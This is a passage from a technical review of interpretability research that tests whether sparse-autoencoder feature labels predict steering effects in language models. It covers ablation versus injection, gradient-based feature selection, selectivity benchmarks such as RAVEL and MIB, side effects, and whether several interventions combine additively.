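The curve for the art feature rises almost throughout, while the curve for the disclaimer feature falls on both sides of zero. Subtracting the disclaimer feature makes disclaimers rarer, which agrees with its label. Adding it should preserve disclaimers or add to them, but at +500 the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". A test at −500 alone would therefore have supported the label, while a test at +500 alone would have refuted it.

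Poor text quality complicates this result. The usual automatic check, which looks for very short outputs and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the 96 answers at +500. Yet vocabulary variety was less than half its normal level, and only 12 answers were varied enough and free of repeated five-word sequences, compared with 89 without steering. So the contemplative voice was real, but most of the answers that used it were partly broken. The curve for a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" also fell at high strength, but the fall was unrelated to the label and happened because the text broke down, with 89% of the outputs there being word loops or gibberish.

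In Gemma-2-2B, the text stayed fluent when a feature labelled as a disclaimer with comparison to humans was subtracted. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, and the share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen take this as their clearest case of a label that covers only part of what a direction does. It is weaker evidence against the label than the Qwen curve, because disclaimers became rarer, as the label implies, and the label leaves open what replaces them. But the replacement was the same every time, which suggests that the direction has to do with who is speaking, and the label omits this.

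It is unclear how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features by a rule fixed in advance and found no further case in which the behaviour switched while the text stayed coherent. The rule did not detect even the disclaimer feature, partly because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths where its style changed. A Llama-3.1-8B feature for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities was clearly effective. Amplifying it brought the expected vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers about soup, engines and tyres, and the answers were as varied as usual.

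### Predicting the effect from activations

If labels are based on activations, it matters how well, if at all, activations predict effects. Guo and colleagues examined this in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as factual recall, antonyms and subtraction. They considered discovery scores, the statistics researchers use to pick out features that accompany a behaviour. One such score is the regression coefficient β, the slope of a line fitted across many prompts to the log-probability of the answer as a function of the projection onto a feature's direction. If β is treated as a prediction, adding one unit of the feature should raise the log-probability by β.

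A two-number example shows how the prediction can fail. Suppose the two entries of the activation are equal on every natural input, h = (x, x), and the output depends only on the second, F(h) = h₂. Regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1, but steering the first entry leaves the output unchanged, so T = 0. The slope is 1 because the second entry varies with the first on natural inputs, whereas steering changes only the first. More natural text would not correct the estimate, because the two entries would still always be equal.

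In the real models, Guo and colleagues steered the ten features with the largest coefficients in each task by a small step in both directions, which gave 380 feature-task pairs. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect T. The two had opposite signs for 50% of the pairs in GPT-2, 43% in Gemma-2-2B, 21% in Gemma-2-9B and 40% in Llama.

These percentages overstate the disagreement because each coefficient came from few prompts. In a simulation where the true coefficient equalled the true effect, noise alone produced opposite signs in almost half of the pairs. A better estimate uses only the 80 pairs for which both the coefficient and the effect, as computed from the model's gradient, differed significantly from zero. Of these, 22 had opposite signs; the count was 10 of 27 in Gemma-2-2B and none of 15 in Gemma-2-9B. Noise does not explain the difference in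 size between coefficients and effects, which was far larger than in the simulation.

Discovery scores differ from labels, and these steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent. The result therefore describes the slope at the starting point rather than visible behaviour. Still, adding a feature may make the correct answer less likely even if someone has labelled it "supports the correct answer" because it is active when the model answers well.

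### Removing a feature and adding it

Ablation and steering test different predictions of a feature's label. If a feature promotes a certain word, removing it where it is active should make the word less likely, and adding it where it is inactive should make the word more likely. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports both tests for the same features.

The experiment used SAEs for two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models. The label of a feature was the token that followed its activations unusually often, compared with how often the token occurs in general. From each layer came the 150 features with the strongest association. The ablation test then used text that had played no part in the labelling. For a feature with the label C, let ΔL(C) be the increase in the model's prediction loss where the next token is C, and ΔL(other) the increase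 elsewhere. The test statistic is

S = [ΔL(C) − ΔL(other)] / standard error

A label counted as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on C rose, meaning that removing the feature worsened the prediction of its own token more than the prediction of other tokens. Many labels were too rare in the new text to test, which left 405 features with matched controls.

Ablation supported 45% of the labels. Among the matched control features, which faced the same test with a label that was not theirs, the rate was 0.5%. So a strong association between a feature and a token is real evidence of a specific effect, and at the same time more than half of the labels went without support. Injection, which activates the feature where it is normally silent, supported 65%. The two tests often disagreed:

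| | Injection supports the label | Injection does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation supports the label | 162 | 21 |
| Ablation does not | 100 | 122 |

Neither test supported the 122 labels in the last cell, 30% of the total.

Redundant information is one reason an ablation can fail. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found another in a toy model with known features. When a network has too few dimensions, it may place two features on one line, pointing in opposite directions. An SAE coordinate cannot be negative, so a coordinate whose direction matches one of these features up to sign may never be active when that feature is present. Ablating it then changes nothing. But its direction still lies on the right line, and steering along it with the correct sign moved the intended feature and almost nothing else. Bal found five such pairs. They show that a feature can pass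 the steering test and fail the ablation test, but not that this happened in Pythia.

The higher rate for injection should be interpreted cautiously because the injection test had no matched controls, and many unrelated features might also have raised the token's probability. Positive controls revealed a different weakness in the ablation test. Each control ablated the gradient of a token's logit, a direction that should influence the token by construction. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M but only 7% in one layer of Pythia-410M, where 93% of the ablations harmed the labelled token less than other tokens. A failed ablation in that layer is therefore almost uninformative. The test seems to work in Pythia-160M, where it supported 40% of the labels. Some of the features with the other 60% of labels may have real effects that are weaker than those of the gradients.

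### Variation between prompts

An average effect can hide failures on individual inputs. Braun and colleagues tested steering vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude of an AI assistant. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 250 questions by subtracting Llama-2-7B-Chat's mean activation on answers that did not show the behaviour from its mean activation on answers that did. They then added the vector to the model's activations while it answered 500 new questions.

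The logit difference moved in the intended direction on average, but it moved in the opposite direction on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, where the direction of the effect on any single question was as hard to predict as a coin toss. The measure counts every decrease, however slight, and a small decrease would rarely change the answer. But a label such as "honesty", without further qualification, implies a shift in the same direction on every question.

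Two properties of the training data predicted where steering would work. Each question has its own difference vector, computed from the activations on its two answers. These vectors pointed in similar directions in the datasets that were easy to steer, but in the hardest ones they were scattered, and many were nearly perpendicular to their average. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the steering direction. Both patterns suggest that some behaviours have no single direction in the model. A difference of means can be computed for any two groups of texts, so computing one doesn't show whether the groups differ in many unrelated ways.

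Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors had similar average effectiveness but pointed in different directions. The cosines between them ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Effectiveness alone therefore cannot show that a vector is *the* direction for a behaviour, since a quite different one may work equally well.

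SAE features vary in similar ways. In 2024, Anthropic published demonstrations of steering in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked for the best way to reach a nearby grocery store, the model suggested walking. When a feature for transit infrastructure was clamped to five times its largest observed activation, the model suggested walking across the bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had difficulty telling thematically similar features apart. They argue that because automatic labels come from activations alone, much of the verification has to come from steering, which is currently too fragile for that purpose.

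### Better strengths or better features

Poorly chosen strengths probably explain only part of these results, though the studies may also have used the wrong features. AxBench chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept separately, and SAE features still scored 0.165. Increasing the strength also doesn't usually correct an effect with the wrong sign. When Guo and colleagues increased their steps to ten standard deviations of the feature's natural variation, the effect had the sign predicted by the model's gradient at the starting point in 379 of 380 cases. Braun and colleagues mostly used a single strength, so a better choice might have enlarged their effects, but the one-third of questions that moved the wrong way would probably have moved further in that direction.

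The choice of features matters much more. In AxBench, the directions that Wu and colleagues trained for both detection and steering scored 0.543 at the same layers and for the same concepts. A single added vector can score over three times as high as the SAE feature with the matching label, so the low score of SAE features is not a limit of steering itself. Arad and colleagues found that SAE steering improved two- to threefold when they discarded features with low output scores, which made it competitive with supervised methods.

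Guo and colleagues tested a cheaper way to select features. The gradient of F with respect to the activation gives the effect of a small step along any direction v:

T ≈ v · ∇F(h)

One backward pass through the network yields the gradient, which gives an estimate of every feature's steering effect. These estimates were tested in 28 combinations of model and task by checking whether they identified the feature with the strongest effect among those that a statistical method had selected. For steps of one standard deviation, the gradient identified the strongest feature in all 28 cases. The statistic used to select the features did so in 4, and random choice would have succeeded in about 3. For steps as large as the feature's maximum activation, the gradient was right in 16 cases, and at five times that size in only 5, because the slope at the starting point no longer describes the network at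 that distance.

This comparison used the same prompts for the gradient and for the steering, which favours the gradient. In a second comparison, Guo and colleagues used separate prompts, choosing sets of up to ten features on some and ablating them on others. The sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect on the answer than those chosen by correlation or by regression coefficient in all 28 combinations. In Gemma-2-9B, the sets chosen by gradient had an average effect of 2.17 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, against 0.03 for those with the largest regression coefficients.

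So the reply is right that many SAE features are effective for steering and that one can find them in advance. It gives less support to the labels, because selecting features by their output effect no longer relies on the activation-based label to predict that effect. The gradient also measures only how strongly a feature moves a chosen answer, and a feature may do so for reasons unrelated to its label. A selected feature's label therefore still needs to be tested on new prompts. The report of that test should also include the number of discarded features, since a 90% success rate among 20 features that passed a filter is no evidence about the 80 that did not.

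## Selectivity and side effects

Changing a feature can have the effect expected from its label and still be evidence against the label. Suppose a feature is labeled "continent", and changing it makes a model place Paris in Asia instead of Europe. If the same change makes the model answer that people in Paris speak Japanese, the feature is not simply "continent" and may represent the whole city. If the label were right, the answer about the continent should change and many other answers should not, but a test of effectiveness checks only that the continent changes.

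Measuring selectivity requires two scores, one for the attribute that should change and one for the attributes that should stay the same.

### Paris and Tokyo in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for this kind of test. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

The test is an interchange intervention. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source is a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city". The intervention copies the proposed continent feature from the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris", and the model then completes the prompt. The same swap is repeated with the prompt "People in Paris speak". The Cause score is the share of continent questions that the model now answers with the source city's continent. The Iso (for "isolate")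 score is the share of questions about other attributes that it still answers correctly for the base city. The final score is the average of the two.

| What the swapped feature carries | Continent of Paris | Language in Paris | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the continent | Asia | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole city | Asia | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing that the model uses | Europe | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

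Since swapping the whole city and swapping nothing both get 0.5, a method has to score clearly above 50% to show any selectivity. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B, using each method's best layer. The scores cover all five types of entity. One test used entities that had played no part in training, and the other used new prompts:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
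| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE result is hard to interpret because the swap did not restore the reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger error makes the method less faithful to the model.

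Distributed alignment search is trained only on the target attribute, and its continent feature also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Adding a penalty for changes in other attributes removed most such effects, so Llama-2 contained a more selective continent feature that the first method had missed. Country and language remained entangled despite the penalty, as did latitude and longitude, and all five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs. Features with more dimensions generally had a higher Cause score and a lower Iso score.

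### RAVEL in later benchmarks

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL. Hoang and colleagues used this version on Gemma-2-2B, with country as the target and attributes such as language and continent as controls. The test learns a mask that selects which SAE features to swap. For one standard SAE with about 65,000 features, the mask selected 12,900, and for two newer designs it selected 2,828 and 3,654. A good score would therefore reflect the combined effect of thousands of features and provide little evidence about any one feature's label.

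The *MIB* benchmark of Mueller and colleagues uses the country, continent and language of cities. Half of its prompts test the attribute that the swap should change and half test an attribute that it should leave alone, so a single accuracy figure reflects both the intended effect and any side effects. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, distributed alignment search reached 85% for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country. Selected SAE features reached 72%, 59% and 56%. For country, the SAE features did no better than swapping the entire activation, which reached 57%.

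Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team improved on the benchmark's baselines for locating variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. If such gains also occur for attributes like these, the poor selectivity may come partly from assuming that an attribute corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace.

### Disjoint effects and independent effects

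The attributes of real cities are correlated, and no choice of prompts can fully remove the correlations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated text so that they could set the correlations. They used a grammar to produce 382,884 sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain varied from 0 to 1 across versions of the data. Only the data for finding features changed, not the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

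The comparison included three SAE designs: the standard one, one that keeps only the k most active features (Top-K), and one that turns on a feature according to its distance from the activation (SpADE). A fourth method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from differences between pairs of activations. The baselines were single neurons, an untrained SAE, public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and supervised probes.

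The first tests measured only correlations between features and concepts. Probes tracked the concepts best, and most methods did worse when the correlation in the training data exceeded 0.5. Most SAE features were informative about only one concept, although it took about ten features to capture a concept well. Judging by these results, steering one feature should mostly affect one concept.

To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues chose for each concept value the feature with the largest estimated effect on a probe for that value. They clamped it to five times its largest observed activation and measured the change with probes on the final layer. Their selectivity score for a feature is

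S = |Δ log p(target)| / Σ |Δ log p(other)|

where the sum covers the values of all other concepts. It leaves out values of the same concept, because more "science" necessarily means less "news". A second score, independence, has the same numerator but divides by the changes that the features for other concepts cause in this target.

Steering made the target concept more likely but also affected many unrelated concepts. With nearly uncorrelated training data (a correlation of 0.1), the reported averages were 0.25 to 0.33 for selectivity and 0.21 to 0.31 for independence. The best single features had selectivity scores between 0.74 and 1.21. Raising the correlation to 0.9 made little difference in most cases, so correlated training data does not explain the side effects. The probes don't seem to explain them either, since on ordinary test sentences each probe was accurate on its own concept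 and at chance on the others.

A selectivity of 0.3 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. The sum runs over seven to nine concept values, so each may have moved less than half as much as the target. The same feature would get a lower score in a study with more concepts. The score is therefore better for comparing features within this experiment than for judging whether a feature is selective enough.

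Mueller, Lee and colleagues then steered two features at once. They call two features disjoint if their joint effect on a concept is the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that steering one feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 4 and those of "positive" by 2, and steering another raises only those of "positive", by 3. If steering both raises the log-odds of "science" by 4 and those of "positive" by 5, the features are disjoint. The first feature is still not selective for science, because steering it also makes the text more positive. Similarly, for real features, the sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00, even though the same features had widespread side effects.

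Mueller, Lee and colleagues conclude that the features act on separate subspaces but are not independent. The lack of independence is better supported than the separate subspaces. In any linear system, effects add up even if the directions overlap. For the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), adding both raises the reading along a by 1.6, the sum of 1 and 0.6. Additivity therefore shows that the features do not interact, but they could still overlap. It shows even less for the sparse shift autoencoders, because they act on the final layer, which the linear probes also read.

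### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing thousands of features against many concepts takes a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which features would have side effects from statistics that take little compute to calculate. For 300 SAE features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction once, at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia, and measured collateral and stability. Collateral is the number of SAE features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05. Stability is the average cosine between the feature's effect on the logits in one passage and its mean effect over all passages.

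The prediction is plausible because the gradient approximation that Guo and colleagues used for answers also applies to later features. A small step moves each of them in proportion to the dot product between the steered direction and that feature's gradient. A direction that lies close to many others is therefore likely to move many later features. The predictors included this crowding, how often the feature is active, which other features are active at the same time, and how strongly its direction affects the logits if no later layer intervenes. A regression learned from four fifths of the features and ranked the rest. The rank correlations between predicted and measured values were as follows, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

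| | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Stability | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Crowding was the best single predictor of side effects in GPT-2, but the direct effect on the logits was the best predictor in Pythia and Llama. A rule of thumb based on one model may therefore fail in another.

A feature that hardly affects anything also has little collateral, so predicting a raw count partly means predicting strength. Duan therefore ran a second test that divided collateral by the size of the effect on the logits. On new passages, the features predicted to be clean had less collateral than those predicted to be messy, by 26% in Llama, 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma. In Pythia the difference was not significant. The clean features were also more stable in GPT-2 and Pythia, but not in the two larger models.

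These predictions help find features with narrow effects, but collateral in this sense does not depend on the features' labels. If steering "Paris" activates a later feature for "France", this counts as much as activating one for "cooking".

### Training features to overlap less

If overlap causes side effects, one can try to reduce it during training. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added a penalty to SAE training equal to λ times the sum of the squared dot products between different dictionary directions. They placed the resulting SAE after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, froze its directions, and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematical word problems.

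They also derived a bound on the side effects. Let the mismatch be the squared distance between the output probabilities that would follow if only the intended feature changed and those that do follow. Under simplifying assumptions, its average over all features is at most

½ ‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Here d is the number of features, μ is the average squared dot product between two of them, and δ is the size of the intervention. K features are active at a time, each with variance σ², and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the output stage can stretch a change. The bound increases with feature overlap and steering strength. But the derivation assumes that the logits depend linearly on the features, so it leaves out any effects that non-linear later layers might add. Training cannot reduce μ to zero, because the SAE has 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, and the Welch bound implies that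 their root-mean-square dot product is at least about 0.02.

To test the method, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's first names and swapped them in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. After an ideal swap from "Mike" to "Paul", the solution would mention Paul, never mention Mike, and reach the same answer. With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The share of correct answers did not differ significantly.

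This is mainly a gain in effectiveness, with weaker evidence for fewer side effects. The overlap between the solutions before and after the swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and it was lower with the two weaker penalties than with no penalty. The model was also retrained around its features, so the result does not make the features of existing models more selective.

Removing a name was easier than inserting one. In Gemma, the old name remained in at most 1% of solutions, whereas the new one was missing from at least a quarter. Miller and colleagues suspect that the alignment of feature directions causes this difference. But their procedure explains part of it, because they tried several insertion strengths and kept only those at which removal nearly always worked. Removal is also easier because any other name, or none, counts as success, while insertion requires one particular name. In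 a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removal was incomplete at every strength.

Another swap replaced "Mike" with a feature that was most active on texts about aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman instead, and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages of letters a year. Few people would have predicted Aquaman from the feature's label.

### Expected consequences and leakage

Some side effects are correct. Japan is in Asia, so if an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, although Huang and colleagues note that a city's country determines its continent but not the reverse. By the same reasoning, the entanglement of country and language might reflect correct inference, and a perfectly selective feature would make the model's answers inconsistent.

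A causal model of the concepts can separate these cases, because it states which attributes depend on which. Suppose that a language model looks up the country, continent and language of a city separately. Changing one should then leave the others alone. Or suppose that it looks up the country first and derives the continent and the language from it. The two causal models predict different answers about Paris:

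| Intervention | Separate lookup | Derived from the country |
|---|---|---|
| Country set to Japan | Japan, Europe, French | Japan, Asia, Japanese |
| Continent set to Asia | France, Asia, French | France, Asia, French |

After an intervention changes the country, "Asia" is an expected consequence in the second model but leakage in the first. If the intervention changes the continent instead, a new country or language is leakage in both models, because the intervention leaves the causes of the continent as they were. Someone who objects that Paris would surely not be in France if it were in Asia is reasoning backwards, from the continent to what could have caused it.

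The *MIB* benchmark uses the first causal model, so it marks "Asia" as an error after a change of country. Distributed alignment search also scored lowest on country, as one would expect if Gemma derives other attributes from it, but overlapping representations would lower the score too. The benchmark's accuracy measure works with any causal model, so one could score the same swaps against the second model's predictions to see which causal model fits better.

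Another check works without choosing between the two models. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but most people speak French in Geneva and German in Zurich. A "country" feature can be copied from each city, separately, into a prompt that asks which language people speak in Tokyo. If the feature carries only "Switzerland", both copies must lead to the same answer, whatever it is. If the Geneva copy leads to "French" and the Zurich copy to "German", the swap has also copied information about the language.

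Side effects also depend on the layer at which the change is made. Changing the country can alter the continent only if the model has not yet derived the continent. In Llama-2, the Iso score of the best country feature rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues interpret this as attributes becoming disentangled. It could also be that the model has already derived the other attributes by layer 16, so changing the country there is too late to affect them.

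Leakage is easiest to distinguish from an expected consequence when the task itself fixes the dependencies. A person's name has no influence on how many pages he writes, so any change from 624 would have been leakage. Removing the carry from 17 + 25 should change only the tens digit, giving 32, so an answer of 33 would be leakage. In ordinary prose, the distinction depends on how the feature is labelled. Mueller, Lee and colleagues used sentences in which voice and domain were independent, but language models learn from real text, where scientific writing may well use the passive more often. If steering towards "science" produces more passive sentences, that is leakage if the feature is labelled as a topic, but an expected consequence if it is labelled as a style.

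Researchers have to specify the causal model's arrows before the test, along with the test's other settings. A side effect along an arrow is acceptable only if it produces the value the causal model predicts. If the continent depends on the country, setting the country to Japan should make the network answer "Asia", and "Africa" would count against the label.

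## Composability of several interventions

Suppose one direction makes a model write in German and another makes it write briefly. If we apply both, we can ask separately whether the two effects add up, whether their order matters, and whether the model then writes brief German. Two vectors added at the same layer give the same activation in either order, but the output may still be neither brief nor German. A model may also combine two meanings correctly even though the measured effects don't add up.

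### A network that needs both features

A network might output 1 if features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. Adding either feature alone to an activation that has neither leaves the output at 0. Summing these two effects predicts an output of 0 when both features are added, but the correct output is 1. Removing either feature alone from an activation that has both lowers the output by 1. Summing these effects predicts an output of −1 when both are removed, but the correct output is 0.

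The effect of A is therefore not a single number. It is 0 without B and 1 with B. The difference between the two is the interaction:

I = g(A and B) − g(A) − g(B) + g(neither) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

Here g is the output when only the features in brackets are present. If the effects add up, I is 0.

Additivity also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that the log-odds of a word are −3 and that each of two features raises them by 2. With both features the log-odds are 1, as addition predicts. The probabilities are 0.05 with neither feature, 0.27 with one and 0.73 with both. Each feature alone adds 0.22 to the probability, so on this scale addition predicts only 0.49 with both.

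### The SAE Additivity Residual

Sixteen features form 120 pairs, 560 triples and many larger groups, each of which may interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, combine all these interactions in one score, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). They take the SAE features that are most active on a prompt, keep the contributions of a subset S, and remove the contributions of the others:

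h(S) = h − Σ fᵢvᵢ, summed over the features i that are not in S

The rest of the activation stays as it was, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Let g(S) be the resulting behaviour, for example the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect form of a verb. The next step is to find the additive formula that fits g best over all subsets:

a(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the features i in S

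Each feature has one fixed effect θᵢ, whichever other features are present. The residual is the share of the variance that this formula leaves unexplained:

SAR₁ = mean of [g(S) − a(S)]² / variance of g(S)

The network that needs both features has four subsets. Its outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The best additive formula has θ₀ = −0.25 and an effect of 0.5 for each feature:

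| Features kept | Output | Additive formula | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

The residual is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third. One can also calculate it from the interaction. Ma and colleagues prove that if each feature is kept independently with probability p, a pair contributes

[p(1 − p)]² × (average I)²

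to the unexplained variance, where the average is over the presence or absence of all other features. With p = ½ and I = 1, this is 1/16 = 0.0625, as in the table. Triples and larger groups contribute similar terms. The residual is 0 if all effects add up. It is 1 if the additive formula does no better than a constant, as with an output that is 1 when exactly one of two features is present.

A low residual implies that some set of fixed effects predicts the combinations well, but not that effects measured by changing one feature at a time would do so, as composability requires. The formula's effects are averages because they are fitted to many combinations. In the example, 0.5 is the average of 0 and 1, and no single ablation would have given that value.

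The residual also depends on p. If each feature in the same network is kept with probability p = 0.9, the variance is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154, the interaction term is 0.0081, and the residual falls from 0.33 to 0.05. A still has no effect without B, but subsets without B are now rare.

### Residuals in language models

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun after a biography, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object, and comparing numbers. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and sampled 384 of their 65,536 subsets, using 256 to fit the formula and 128 to test it.

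Together with further layers and four smaller models, this gave 57 settings, and the median residual was above zero in all of them. Control tests with a purely linear output gave zero up to rounding error, so the interactions are real. Any non-linear network would have some, so their size is more informative. At the main layer of each model, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so fixed individual effects explained at least 92% of the variance. They were less reliable for predicting whether a subset would score above or below the intact activation, and were wrong for 5% to 13% of subsets, depending on the model and behaviour.

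Residuals were usually larger at early layers, where more layers remain in which the interventions can interact. For copying in Mistral, the median residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if the network's response is nonlinear but closer to linear for small changes.

Ma and colleagues then added a term for each of the 120 pairs. This raised rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured behaviour on new subsets, in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. Adding 120 randomly chosen triples instead worked less well, so the gain does not come merely from having more coefficients.

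Steering several features at once was much harder to predict. Ma and colleagues took 16 SAE features, each from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and their fixed steering strengths from an earlier project, CorrSteer. They tested 1,024 combinations of these features and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. The additive formula left 64% of the variance on new combinations unexplained, and its rank fidelity was 0.5874. Adding pair terms reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790.

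The gain varied between subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. With 100 questions per subject, some of this variation is probably noise. Measuring accuracy instead of logits may also explain part of the difference from the first experiments, because accuracy misses effects too small to change an answer.

### Rotated features as a control

A low residual could simply mean that the rest of the network is nearly linear over the tested range. The effects of any directions would then add up. To test this, Ma and colleagues divided the same part of the activation into 16 different pieces, each a mixture of the original contributions. With three contributions a, b and c, the pieces could be

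(2b + 2c − a)/3, (2a + 2c − b)/3 and (2a + 2b − c)/3

The mixtures span the same subspace as a, b and c and have the same sum. Keeping all or none of them therefore gives the same activation as keeping all or none of a, b and c, and the average size of the disturbance over all subsets is also the same. The mixtures come from a rotation that leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Ma and colleagues used eight random rotations per prompt.

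The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated pieces in all 18 comparisons. The medians were 0.022 and 0.120 for verb agreement in Mistral, but almost equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656, for number comparison in the same model. The later layers were the same in each comparison, so the residual depends on how the activation is divided as well as on the near-linearity of those layers.

The comparison may exaggerate this advantage. Removing an SAE feature sets it to zero, its value on most text, but keeping only the first mixture in the example leaves *a* at −1/3 of its original strength, and keeping only the other two leaves it at 4/3. Later layers may respond less regularly to such unusual values, whatever the features mean. The residual also doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling the labels of all 16 features wouldn't change it.

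Good reconstruction does not guarantee additive effects. In a comparison of six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, the residual correlated with how often the additive formula predicted a change in the wrong direction (0.27 to 0.43, depending on the behaviour). The correlations for reconstruction error were between −0.11 and −0.01.

### Order of application

Steering vectors added at different layers take effect in the order of the layers. Order matters for clamping when the directions overlap, and it can matter a great deal for interventions that change a model's weights.

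Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied 417 combinations of such interventions, which edited facts, removed dangerous knowledge ("unlearning") or compressed the model. For two interventions and a score between 0 and 1, they define order sensitivity as

| score with i first, then j − score with j first, then i |

A second measure, order-free error, is 1 minus the score in the better order. One experiment in Llama-3 8B combined fact editing by fine-tuning with an unlearning method called gradient difference. For edit success, the order-free error was 0.01 and the order sensitivity was 0.67, so the edits scored 0.99 in one order and 0.32 in the other. With representation misdirection, another unlearning method, the order sensitivity was only 0.01.

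A test of general knowledge would have missed some of these failures. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined the editing method MEMIT with a method that deletes a quarter of the weights, the order of the two changed the success of the edits by 0.24 but made almost no difference to general knowledge. These results don't carry over directly to features. An editing method computes its update from the current weights, so changing the order can change the update itself, whereas a steering vector computed in advance stays the same.

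Order can also matter for interventions on a model's input. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained artificial tokens to have the same effect as instructions such as "Answer in Spanish". When they gave Qwen3-8B two of these tokens in a row, the share of outputs that followed both instructions differed by 25.3 percentage points between the two orders. They then trained another token on pairs of instructions to mean "and". Placing it between the two reduced the difference to 5.3 points. On combinations it had not been trained on, it raised the success rate from 62.1% to 76.9%, while the ordinary word "and" raised it to 66.4%. Each instruction token worked well alone, so the failures came mainly from combining them.

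### Countries and relations

Testing whether features combine in meaning requires a task in which the correct answer depends on two things at once. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used questions about a country and a relation, such as its capital or language. They searched Gemma-2-2B for groups of SAE features in successive layers whose activity rises and falls together over the tokens of a prompt. From these they selected one group for each of ten countries and one for each of three relations. They replaced one country or relation with another by ablating the group for the one in the prompt and amplifying the group for the new one.

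If the prompt asks for the capital of China, the expected answers are as follows:

| | Capital | Language |
|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing | Chinese |
| Nigeria | Abuja | English |

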